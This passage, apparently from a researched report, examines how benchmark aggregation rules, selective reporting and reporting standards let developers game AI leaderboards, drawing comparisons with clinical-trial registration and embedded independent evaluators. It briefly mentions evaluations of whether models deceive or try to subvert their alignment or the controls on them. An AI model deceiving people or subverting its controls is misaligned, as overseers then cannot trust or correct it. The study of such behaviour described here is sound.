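This is a cycle, so no ranking of the three models agrees with all three votes. Each developer could truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on most metrics.

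The operator can break the cycle by counting one metric twice, but the choice of metric decides the winner. If accuracy counts twice, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by three votes to one and ties with GPT-3.5, so it is the only unbeaten model. Counting time twice makes Qwen1.5 the only unbeaten model, and counting length twice does the same for GPT-3.5. An operator could count accuracy twice by accident by including two of the four versions that HELM records on MMLU, which differ only in how strictly the answer must match the key.

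Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They checked every set of three models on every set of three metrics from a list of six. With 22 models, that makes 30,800 combinations per subject. If three metrics ranked three models at random, about one combination in 18 would contain a cycle, so it would be surprising not to find any. Finding a cycle in most subjects therefore doesn't show that a reader is likely to encounter one.

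A second experiment gives a better idea of how often voting fails. The researchers held a vote on every subject for each combination of 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics. The votes gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. They were always consistent when the metrics were three versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when the metrics were one version of accuracy, time and length.

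### How a new model can reorder the others

Averaging ranks always gives a consistent order, but adding a new model can change the order of two others. On High School World History, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This lowered Opus's rank on time by one place but left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although no existing model's results had changed. Adding models in this way reversed the order of at least one of the 105 pairs of models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

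Mean win rate has the same weakness. It is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it ranks models in the same order as their average rank. Zhang and Hardt give a nine-task example that adds a fourth model, D, to three others.

| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
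| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie for first place with ten wins each. Afterwards, B leads with 19 wins to A's 16, although A still beats B on six of the nine tasks. (The paper prints 17 for A, but the order is the same.)

The example also shows how a developer could exploit win rates. D comes directly behind B on every task, as a slightly smaller version of B might. B therefore beats D nine times, while A beats it only six times. B's developer could take first place by entering a weaker version of its own model. Companies often release a model in several sizes for commercial reasons, so this can happen without any intent to game the ranking.

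### When voting gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to cope with every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns under which voting on pairs satisfies all the other conditions:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models fit on a line, for example from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
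- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one group entirely above the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better.
- Nearly identical rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The first two patterns guarantee this only for an odd number of metrics.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, because that model can go in the middle of the line. In Formal Logic, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so no model fits in the middle. For the subject Human Aging, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with two versions of GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. But the older GPT-4 was never last, and it beat each of the others on two of the three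 metrics.

At least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics. The most common pattern was single-peaked rankings, which held on every subject for 99% of combinations that used only versions of accuracy, but for 33% of those that included time or length. So the guarantee applies most often when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, and combining such metrics adds little information to a ranking from one of them.

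When the patterns are absent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest first testing whether the votes are consistent anyway. If they aren't, the operator can check whether one model beats every other. Failing that, it can publish the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, with seven older machine-learning methods judged on accuracy, training time and running time. Only four datasets fitted one of the patterns, but 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist.

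A shortlist is less convenient for a headline, but it avoids imposing an order that the metrics don't support. Even consistent rankings can change with the sample of questions. When the researchers randomly resampled the original MMLU questions, the winner on accuracy, time and length stayed the same in 87% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### Diversity against stability

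Conflicting metrics make a suite harder to game, but Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks whose tasks rank models differently also give less stable overall rankings. They measured diversity by how much the model rankings differed from task to task, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for no agreement. They measured sensitivity by how far they could move the final ranking with changes that should not matter.

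The irrelevant change was to add weaker models to ordinal benchmarks and, in cardinal ones, to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Random answers don't change which model is better at the task, but they shrink the gaps between scores and so reduce the task's influence on the ranking. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task and loses by 12 on another, so B leads by one point on average. If random answers halve the gap on the second task, A leads by two points.

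Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive. The two extremes are a benchmark made of copies of one task, which would be perfectly stable, and one made of random rankings, which would be perfectly diverse. No existing benchmark did better than a simple compromise between them.

The sensitivity measure records the largest shift in ranking the researchers could produce, so a typical change would move a ranking less. Still, the result weakens the case for combining a varied suite's metrics into one ranking. The more the metrics differ from one another, the more the final order depends on details that have nothing to do with the models' abilities. Publishing the metrics separately avoids this, though readers who want a single answer will have to choose their own weights.

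### How many tests a developer would have to train on

The way an operator combines scores also affects how much a developer gains from training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a suite's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It assumes that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else.

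When the ranking uses the mean, a developer's best strategy is to train on the datasets with the most room for improvement. If the leader averages 80% over 57 subjects and the developer's model averages 70%, the model needs 570 more points in total to catch up. Ten subjects on which it scores 40% would be enough, since they could add 60 points each. Under mean win rate, raising a score from 40% to 100% only adds wins over the models that scored in between, so the developer has to improve on many more subjects.

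The researchers applied this to 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The last two columns show how many datasets the median model would have to train on. In a pairwise majority ranking, model A ranks above model B if A does better on most datasets.

| Ranking rule | Can a new model reorder two others? | Can it produce a cycle? | MMLU, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 |
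|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | No | No | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | No | No | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | Yes | No | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest of the four to game by training, but it is the only one that a developer can game by entering an extra model. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM first chose mean win rate because its scenarios used metrics with different scales. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard switched to mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison. By these figures, the switch stopped new models from changing the order of existing ones but increased the benefit of training on the tests.

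Gaming by developers near the top may be a bigger concern than gaming by the developer of the median model, because they have more to gain and need a smaller improvement to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could have reached first place under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority. So pairwise majority best protected first place against close contenders, although it looked weak for the median model.

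Finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. This offers little protection against gaming in practice, because the researchers found exact answers for both suites with standard software, and a developer could do the same.

Assuming perfect scores overstates what a developer can gain from leaked test items, which often raise a score only partly and can harm performance elsewhere. Assuming that other scores stay the same may understate the gain, because practice on one multiple-choice exam could help with the next, and the developer would then need fewer datasets than the table suggests. The comparison between rules is therefore more reliable than the individual numbers.

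### Balance of Benchmarks

These calculations assume a complete table of scores, which developers' own reports don't provide. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-published scores in a table called WildScores. The table has 354 rows for model configurations and 148 columns for benchmarks, and the scores fill only 10.3% of its cells.

To compare models that took different tests, Lin and Lin fit a response curve to each benchmark:

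- expected score = Φ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software starts with rough estimates of ability, fits the curves to them, uses the curves to improve the estimates, and repeats this for six rounds. Scores far from the curve count less.

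Response curves correct the ranking in the missing-score example. If all three tests have *a* = 1 and Model A has an ability of 1, A's scores of 80%, 70% and 50% imply difficulties of about 0.16, 0.48 and 1. Model B's scores of 78% and 68% then put its ability at about 0.94, just below A's. B no longer gains by skipping the hard test, because A's 50% on it is attributed to the test's difficulty and doesn't lower A's estimated ability.

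However, the method in effect treats B as if it had scored about 47% on the missing test. If B's developer had seen a score of 20% and decided not to publish it, the omission would still help B. Response curves remove the reward for skipping hard tests, but not for hiding unexpectedly bad results. Lin and Lin acknowledge that unreported scores may differ from reported ones, and nobody can tell from the published scores alone whether they do.

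### Near-duplicate benchmarks

If a table contains five versions of one test, an equal-weight ranking counts the same skill five times. Lin and Lin reduce the weight of such groups by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance *d* between two lists shows how much the descriptions differ. The weights are:

- similarity of two benchmarks: *k* = exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²), where *h* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance
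- weight of a benchmark = 1 / (the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself)

A benchmark with no similarity to any other has a weight of 1. Five identical copies have a weight of 1/5 each, so together they count as one test. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 to each other have a weight of 1/1.5 each, or about 1.33 together.

To test this, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to WildScores and recalculated the ranking, repeating this for eight benchmarks separately. Copies contain no new information, so ideally the ranking should not change.

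| Method | Average change in rank, in places |
|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 5.91 |
| Response curves with equal weights | 1.95 |
| Response curves with reduced weights for similar benchmarks | 0.63 |

Even an average change of 1.95 places is small among 354 configurations, but some models moved much further, by up to 44 places with the reduced weights. The method also depends on wording, as the average change rose from 0.63 to 0.96 places when the copies had paraphrased descriptions.

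### Why weights must depend on what each model reports

Giving each benchmark a fixed weight works badly when models report different benchmarks from a group of similar ones. Suppose a table contains five nearly identical coding tests, each with a weight of 1/5. Coding then counts as one full test for a model that reports all five, but as only a fifth of a test for a model that reports one. A developer whose model codes poorly could publish a single coding result, which would look more open than publishing none but would barely affect the model's rank.

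Lin and Lin found this effect when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its copies. The average change in rank was 0.76 places with the reduced weights and 0.68 with equal ones, so the correction made the ranking worse. Low overlap is normal in WildScores, where, for a typical benchmark and its closest neighbour, only about 36% of the models with a score on one also have a score on the other.

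The solution is to calculate the weights separately for each model, adding up similarities only over the benchmarks that it reports. If a model reports only one of the five coding tests, that test gets the full weight of 1, and if it reports all five, each gets 1/5. With copies for a quarter of the models, this reduced the average change in rank from 0.76 places to 0.15, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. It beat equal weights in all 88 scenarios that Lin and Lin tried with response curves.

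The weights make a ranking steadier, but there is no good evidence that they make it more accurate. Lin and Lin hid some benchmarks and checked how well each ranking predicted the order of the models on them. Reduced weights did about as well as equal weights. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selected ten helped more, raising the correlation with the hidden results from 0.80 to 0.84 in the stricter of two comparisons. But when they excluded 38 benchmarks with unresolved differences in test conditions, the gain in the broader comparison shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Treating scores from different harnesses equally may therefore be a bigger problem than duplicates.

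### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its formula is

- expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The software chose the values that minimised the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

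Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

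The current version replaces least squares with a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and known errors in the tests, because scores near either extreme are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

Epoch AI's index depends much less on developers' choices than WildScores does. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards, and uses developers' reports for only 14, most of them older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, but argues that the other sources reduce this bias because they report scores regardless of outcome. It also acknowledges that the index will overestimate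 models that developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's index gives an advantage to models tested at several settings, such as different levels of effort, because it takes a model's highest score on each benchmark. This suits the index's aim of measuring the most a model can do. But a model tested at five settings has five chances at a lucky score on each benchmark, and its index value may combine settings that no customer would use together.

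Splitting a benchmark can also change the index. Ho and colleagues point out that dividing a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight of its questions. Suppose three benchmarks with equal slopes, taken separately, put a model at 150, 150 and 156. If the scores are near the middle of the range, the combined estimate is about 152. Splitting the third benchmark adds another estimate of about 156 and raises the combined estimate to about 153, although the model has answered no new questions.

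The Bayesian version seems to share this weakness, because it still treats each listed benchmark as separate evidence. Splitting a benchmark may also narrow its range of plausible values, as if there were more data. Epoch AI prevents one form of double counting by using only the newer version of FrontierMath when a model has scores on both. But it lists FrontierMath's easier tiers and its hardest tier separately, along with two generations of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld. The tests in each pair differ in content and difficulty, so the splits aren't arbitrary, but they give some skills more than one entry. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the model to results on individual questions, which would make the grouping of questions into benchmarks matter less. They used averages because many benchmarks don't publish question-level results.

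The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking because models from different companies have different strengths. In the 2025 data, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Adding more coding tests would therefore have raised Claude models in the index, and adding more image tests would have raised Gemini models, even if the models themselves stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by calculating separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its overall score suggests.

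## Whether reporting requirements change what developers report

Weighting can correct a ranking for duplicate benchmarks, but it can't recover scores that developers decided not to publish. Reporting standards are supposed to bring those scores into the open. The argument that they prevent gaming has five premises:

- The standard fixes in advance what developers must show.
- Developers comply with it.
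- Outsiders can detect departures from it.
- A detected departure costs the developer something.
- Developers don't respond by training their models for the listed tests.

Detection and cost depend on each other. If gaming a metric is worth *G* to a developer, outsiders detect it with probability *q*, and detection costs the developer *C*, then gaming pays on average whenever

- *G* > *q* × *C*

A reporting standard won't deter developers who face no consequences for departing from it, even if outsiders can see every departure. Whether developers train for the listed tests is a question about overfitting and needs separate evidence. There is some evidence on the other four premises from AI research and much more from medicine.

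### The NeurIPS checklist and code policy

In 2019 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to fill in a checklist about their methods, at submission and again before publication. It also expected, but did not require, accepted papers on new algorithms to come with code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reported that fewer than 50% of final papers came with code in 2018 and 74.4% in 2019. Some of that rise may reflect a wider trend. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019, but it had also begun to encourage code submission, so its figure doesn't show what would have happened without a policy.

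On the checklist, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission. Reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some may have overlooked the code. For 36% of papers, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results, an answer that still counts as completing the form. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so authors seem to have claimed an exemption that is hard to justify for at least a quarter of all papers. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

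In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items, including code, datasets and hardware. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open datasets rose from 11% to 64%. To see whether checklists had contributed, they fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist (or, at one conference, an optional statement) and another to the years after. The later line was steeper in 15 of 35 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. They found no statistical evidence that checklists had sped up the improvement, which was already under way.

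This test could easily have missed a real effect. Separate trend lines don't capture a one-off jump in the year a checklist is introduced. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and the share of papers with open datasets was already nearing its ceiling, reaching 91% by 2024. At NeurIPS, which had the earliest checklist, five of the seven trends became steeper, compared with ten of 28 at the other conferences. Hardware descriptions began improving faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the annual increase rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. Checklists may work best for factual details that are easy to report but that authors would otherwise forget.

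Results were similar at language-processing conferences. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that papers submitted with a checklist reported eight of its ten items more often than 50 earlier papers did, though the improvement may then have stalled. Some of the gain may reflect authors' optimism about their own reporting, because the later figures came from their answers, while the earlier ones came from researchers reading the papers.

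### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on publicity, because nobody can reject a launch announcement the way conference organisers can reject a paper. For the index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to test results.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Source of the information |
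|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Most companies submitted reports; researchers collected information on six |

The 2024 rise came largely from asking companies for information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators for the 2024 edition. This is probably the clearest case of AI companies disclosing more because they were asked to report and told their scores would be published.

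The fall in the mean score in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 each. Without those two, the mean would have been about 46, so their low scores explain only part of the fall. Some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

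Companies scored poorly on the indicators most relevant to gaming. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test items, which readers need to know to judge contamination. Companies published many evaluation results but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low position but have little reason to aim for a high one. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and Mistral's by 37, which suggests that even a low position does companies little harm.

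### No before-and-after study of gaming

No published study appears to have compared metric gaming by AI developers before and after a reporting standard took effect. The NeurIPS studies and the Transparency Index measure documentation, and a developer can fully document a score that was picked as the best of 27 attempts. They also do not test whether deciding in advance which results must be reported would help, because none of these standards requires authors to report particular benchmarks or metrics.

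Arena's operators could run such a study because they hold dated votes from before and after they changed their rules on private testing. They could check whether new models' ratings now fall less once fresh votes arrive than they did before the change. The study would cover only one leaderboard, but it would measure gaming itself rather than compliance with reporting rules.

### Registration and positive results in heart trials

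Medical researchers face a similar temptation. A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and researchers who choose the main one after seeing the results can often find one that improved. To guard against this, researchers register the trial's primary outcome, the one used to judge whether the treatment worked, in a public database before they report any results.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They included all 55 that met their criteria.

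| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The drop in successes is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0005). The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If researchers had been free to make those outcomes primary, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is about the old rate.

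Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Newer drugs might have faced tougher comparisons, but 60% of the older trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Drug companies might have become less involved, but they contributed money or medicine to 23 of the 25 later trials. Later trials might also have set harder goals, since many of the older ones measured blood pressure or the width of an artery rather than deaths. But among the trials in the paper's list whose primary outcome was death or a cardiovascular event, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

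The difference between the earlier and later trials could have other explanations. Ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment has less to add, and the Institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

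Many of the later trials must have registered partway through, because 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, when the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Late registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering in advance. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design can't show causation. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but these data can't show how much.

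### Switched outcomes in leading journals

Registration helps only if researchers go on to report what they registered. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, 67 in all. The five journals had all endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines under which researchers must report every planned outcome and declare any change. The team compared each paper with the trial's protocol or registry entry from before the trial began:

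- primary outcomes reported correctly: 74 of 97 (76%)
- secondary outcomes reported correctly: 450 of 818 (55%)
- new outcomes added without saying so: 365, or 5.4 per trial
- trials with at least one breach of CONSORT: 58 of 67 (87%)

The last figure is high partly because a single undeclared secondary outcome counts as a breach. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome altogether, which is a more serious fault. The team did not record why outcomes were changed, and some changes may have had good scientific reasons that the trial researchers failed to mention. The project had no comparison group without registration or CONSORT, so it can't show how much outcome switching those rules had already prevented.

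Compliance was therefore poor, but detection worked well. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, and the team knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it identified. It could check the papers only because the trials' outcomes had been registered. But few people do this work routinely, so researchers who switched outcomes usually had little chance of being caught.

Misreporting also had few consequences once it was found, because journals that had publicly endorsed the standard were unwilling to enforce it against papers they had already published. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors didn't accept the rule, and *The New England Journal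 of Medicine* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

### What CONSORT changed

The guidelines seem to have improved documentation. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. For example, these reports were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment, which means keeping staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will receive.

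None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may be more careful in other ways. Three of the five reviewers also led the CONSORT group. The reviewers acknowledged that journals had not sent authors a clear message about endorsement, so the comparison probably understates what firm enforcement could achieve.

*Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the reporting of 21,041 trials. The share of CONSORT items that researchers reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% in 2010–2024. CONSORT first appeared in 1996, so the earliest papers could not have followed it, and the general improvement in scientific reporting may account for part of the rise.

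Even in the latest period, researchers left out more than 40% of the items. Across all years, only 16% described how they concealed the allocation and 2% said where to find the protocol. Some of these details may have been in supplements that the model didn't read. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the model's judgements rated 81% as fully correct and 8% as wrong.

### How far model releases resemble clinical trials

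Drug trials and model releases are most alike in that the people running the tests usually want a good outcome, can measure many things and choose which results to emphasise. Researchers who highlight lower blood pressure when a heart drug fails to reduce deaths are doing much the same as developers who leave a benchmark's primary metric out of a launch table and report an easier one.

A clinical trial can take years, so researchers can name an outcome before any results exist. An AI developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and announce which ones count after seeing the scores. Regulators can also refuse to approve a drug, and journals can refuse to publish a trial, whereas a developer publishes its launch table on its own website. A general-purpose model has many uses, so it would be unreasonable to ask its developer to name one benchmark that decides whether the release succeeded.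 Unlike a drug, a model can also be trained to do well on a particular test.

Repeating a test costs much less in AI than in medicine, as HELM showed, so outsiders can often expose an inflated score without relying on the developer's documentation. They still can't see tests the developer ran but didn't publish, a problem that registration addresses in medicine.

### Registering evaluations in advance

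A developer could register an evaluation by publishing a plan before the final test. The plan would name the model version, benchmarks, metrics, harness, compute budget and number of runs. A company that wanted to keep its launch secret could first publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the file, and release the plan later. Anyone could then recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had changed the plan. If OpenAI had registered a plan to report the binary score on OSWorld 2.0, it could not have dropped the score unnoticed. The field for such plans in Evaluation Cards is empty, which suggests that the practice is rare.

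A hash proves when a plan existed but not that the developer wrote it before running the tests. To ensure that order, someone else must hold the test items until the developer has registered the plan. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system, modelled on supervised exams. The items stay secret until the test begins, and every model runs in the same sealed environment. The test's owners publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand and later reveal a random part of the test, so that outsiders can check that nobody altered it.

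Wohnig and colleagues want benchmarks to be "robust by construction rather than reliant on courtesy or goodwill". That is the right aim, because relying on goodwill worked poorly at the medical journals. They have built a prototype and argue for the design, but their paper contains no evidence that it reduces gaming. The design also requires trusting the network of people who write and hold the questions, instead of the developer.

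### Legal duties

Laws can punish a missing result much more severely than an angry letter can. In the EU, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report must describe how the company ran and scored its risk evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking the most flattering answers. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

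California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), as enacted, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in AI sales. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year.

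These rules bind developers more firmly than any voluntary form, but they apply to results about severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer that omits a metric on OSWorld, or picks the best of 27 variants for a chatbot leaderboard, would not normally breach them. While a developer wants a high score for coding, it may prefer a low score for bioweapons knowledge, and it can get one by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance. Legally required reports may therefore help regulators detect understated risk without doing much to prevent overstated ability.

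Public readers also get less than regulators. The EU reports go to the AI Office, and under the code, companies are expected to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the Transparency Index, mainly because they disclosed more about how people may use the models. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

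### Evaluators inside the companies

Regulators mostly see what a developer sends them, but evaluators who work inside the company may also see what it leaves out. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an evaluation group, employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members.

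Redactions can still remove much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they seldom know when they read a launch table.

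An outside evaluator has already used its right to publish to disagree with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has little reason to publicise such a judgement itself, so this is modest evidence that outside evaluators can change what the public learns.

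OpenAI followed in November with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to redact confidential information and request delays. The terms differ between groups:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.
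- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Both companies have also pledged to work with outside evaluators under a White House accord, but they still choose which evaluators get access.

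These arrangements cover risk and alignment, not the scores in launch tables. Transluce's work comes closest to covering those scores, because it reviews the quality of a company's own evaluations. An evaluator with access to internal records could also count how many variants, harnesses and settings a company tried before publishing a score. Publishing that count would reveal few trade secrets, and it would give readers the one fact about selective reporting that they can't get from a disclosure form or by testing the model themselves.

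### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Leaderboard owners could impose a reporting rule without a new law or access to a company. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements its tests contained, how they tried to limit leaks and what uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would include a second score on that part. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

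The main example is OpenAI's advice on coding tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced 18 months earlier, no longer measured the coding ability of leading models, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

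The audit makes the 80.3% score very hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. A separate score for those tasks would remove this uncertainty, but outsiders can't calculate one because OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

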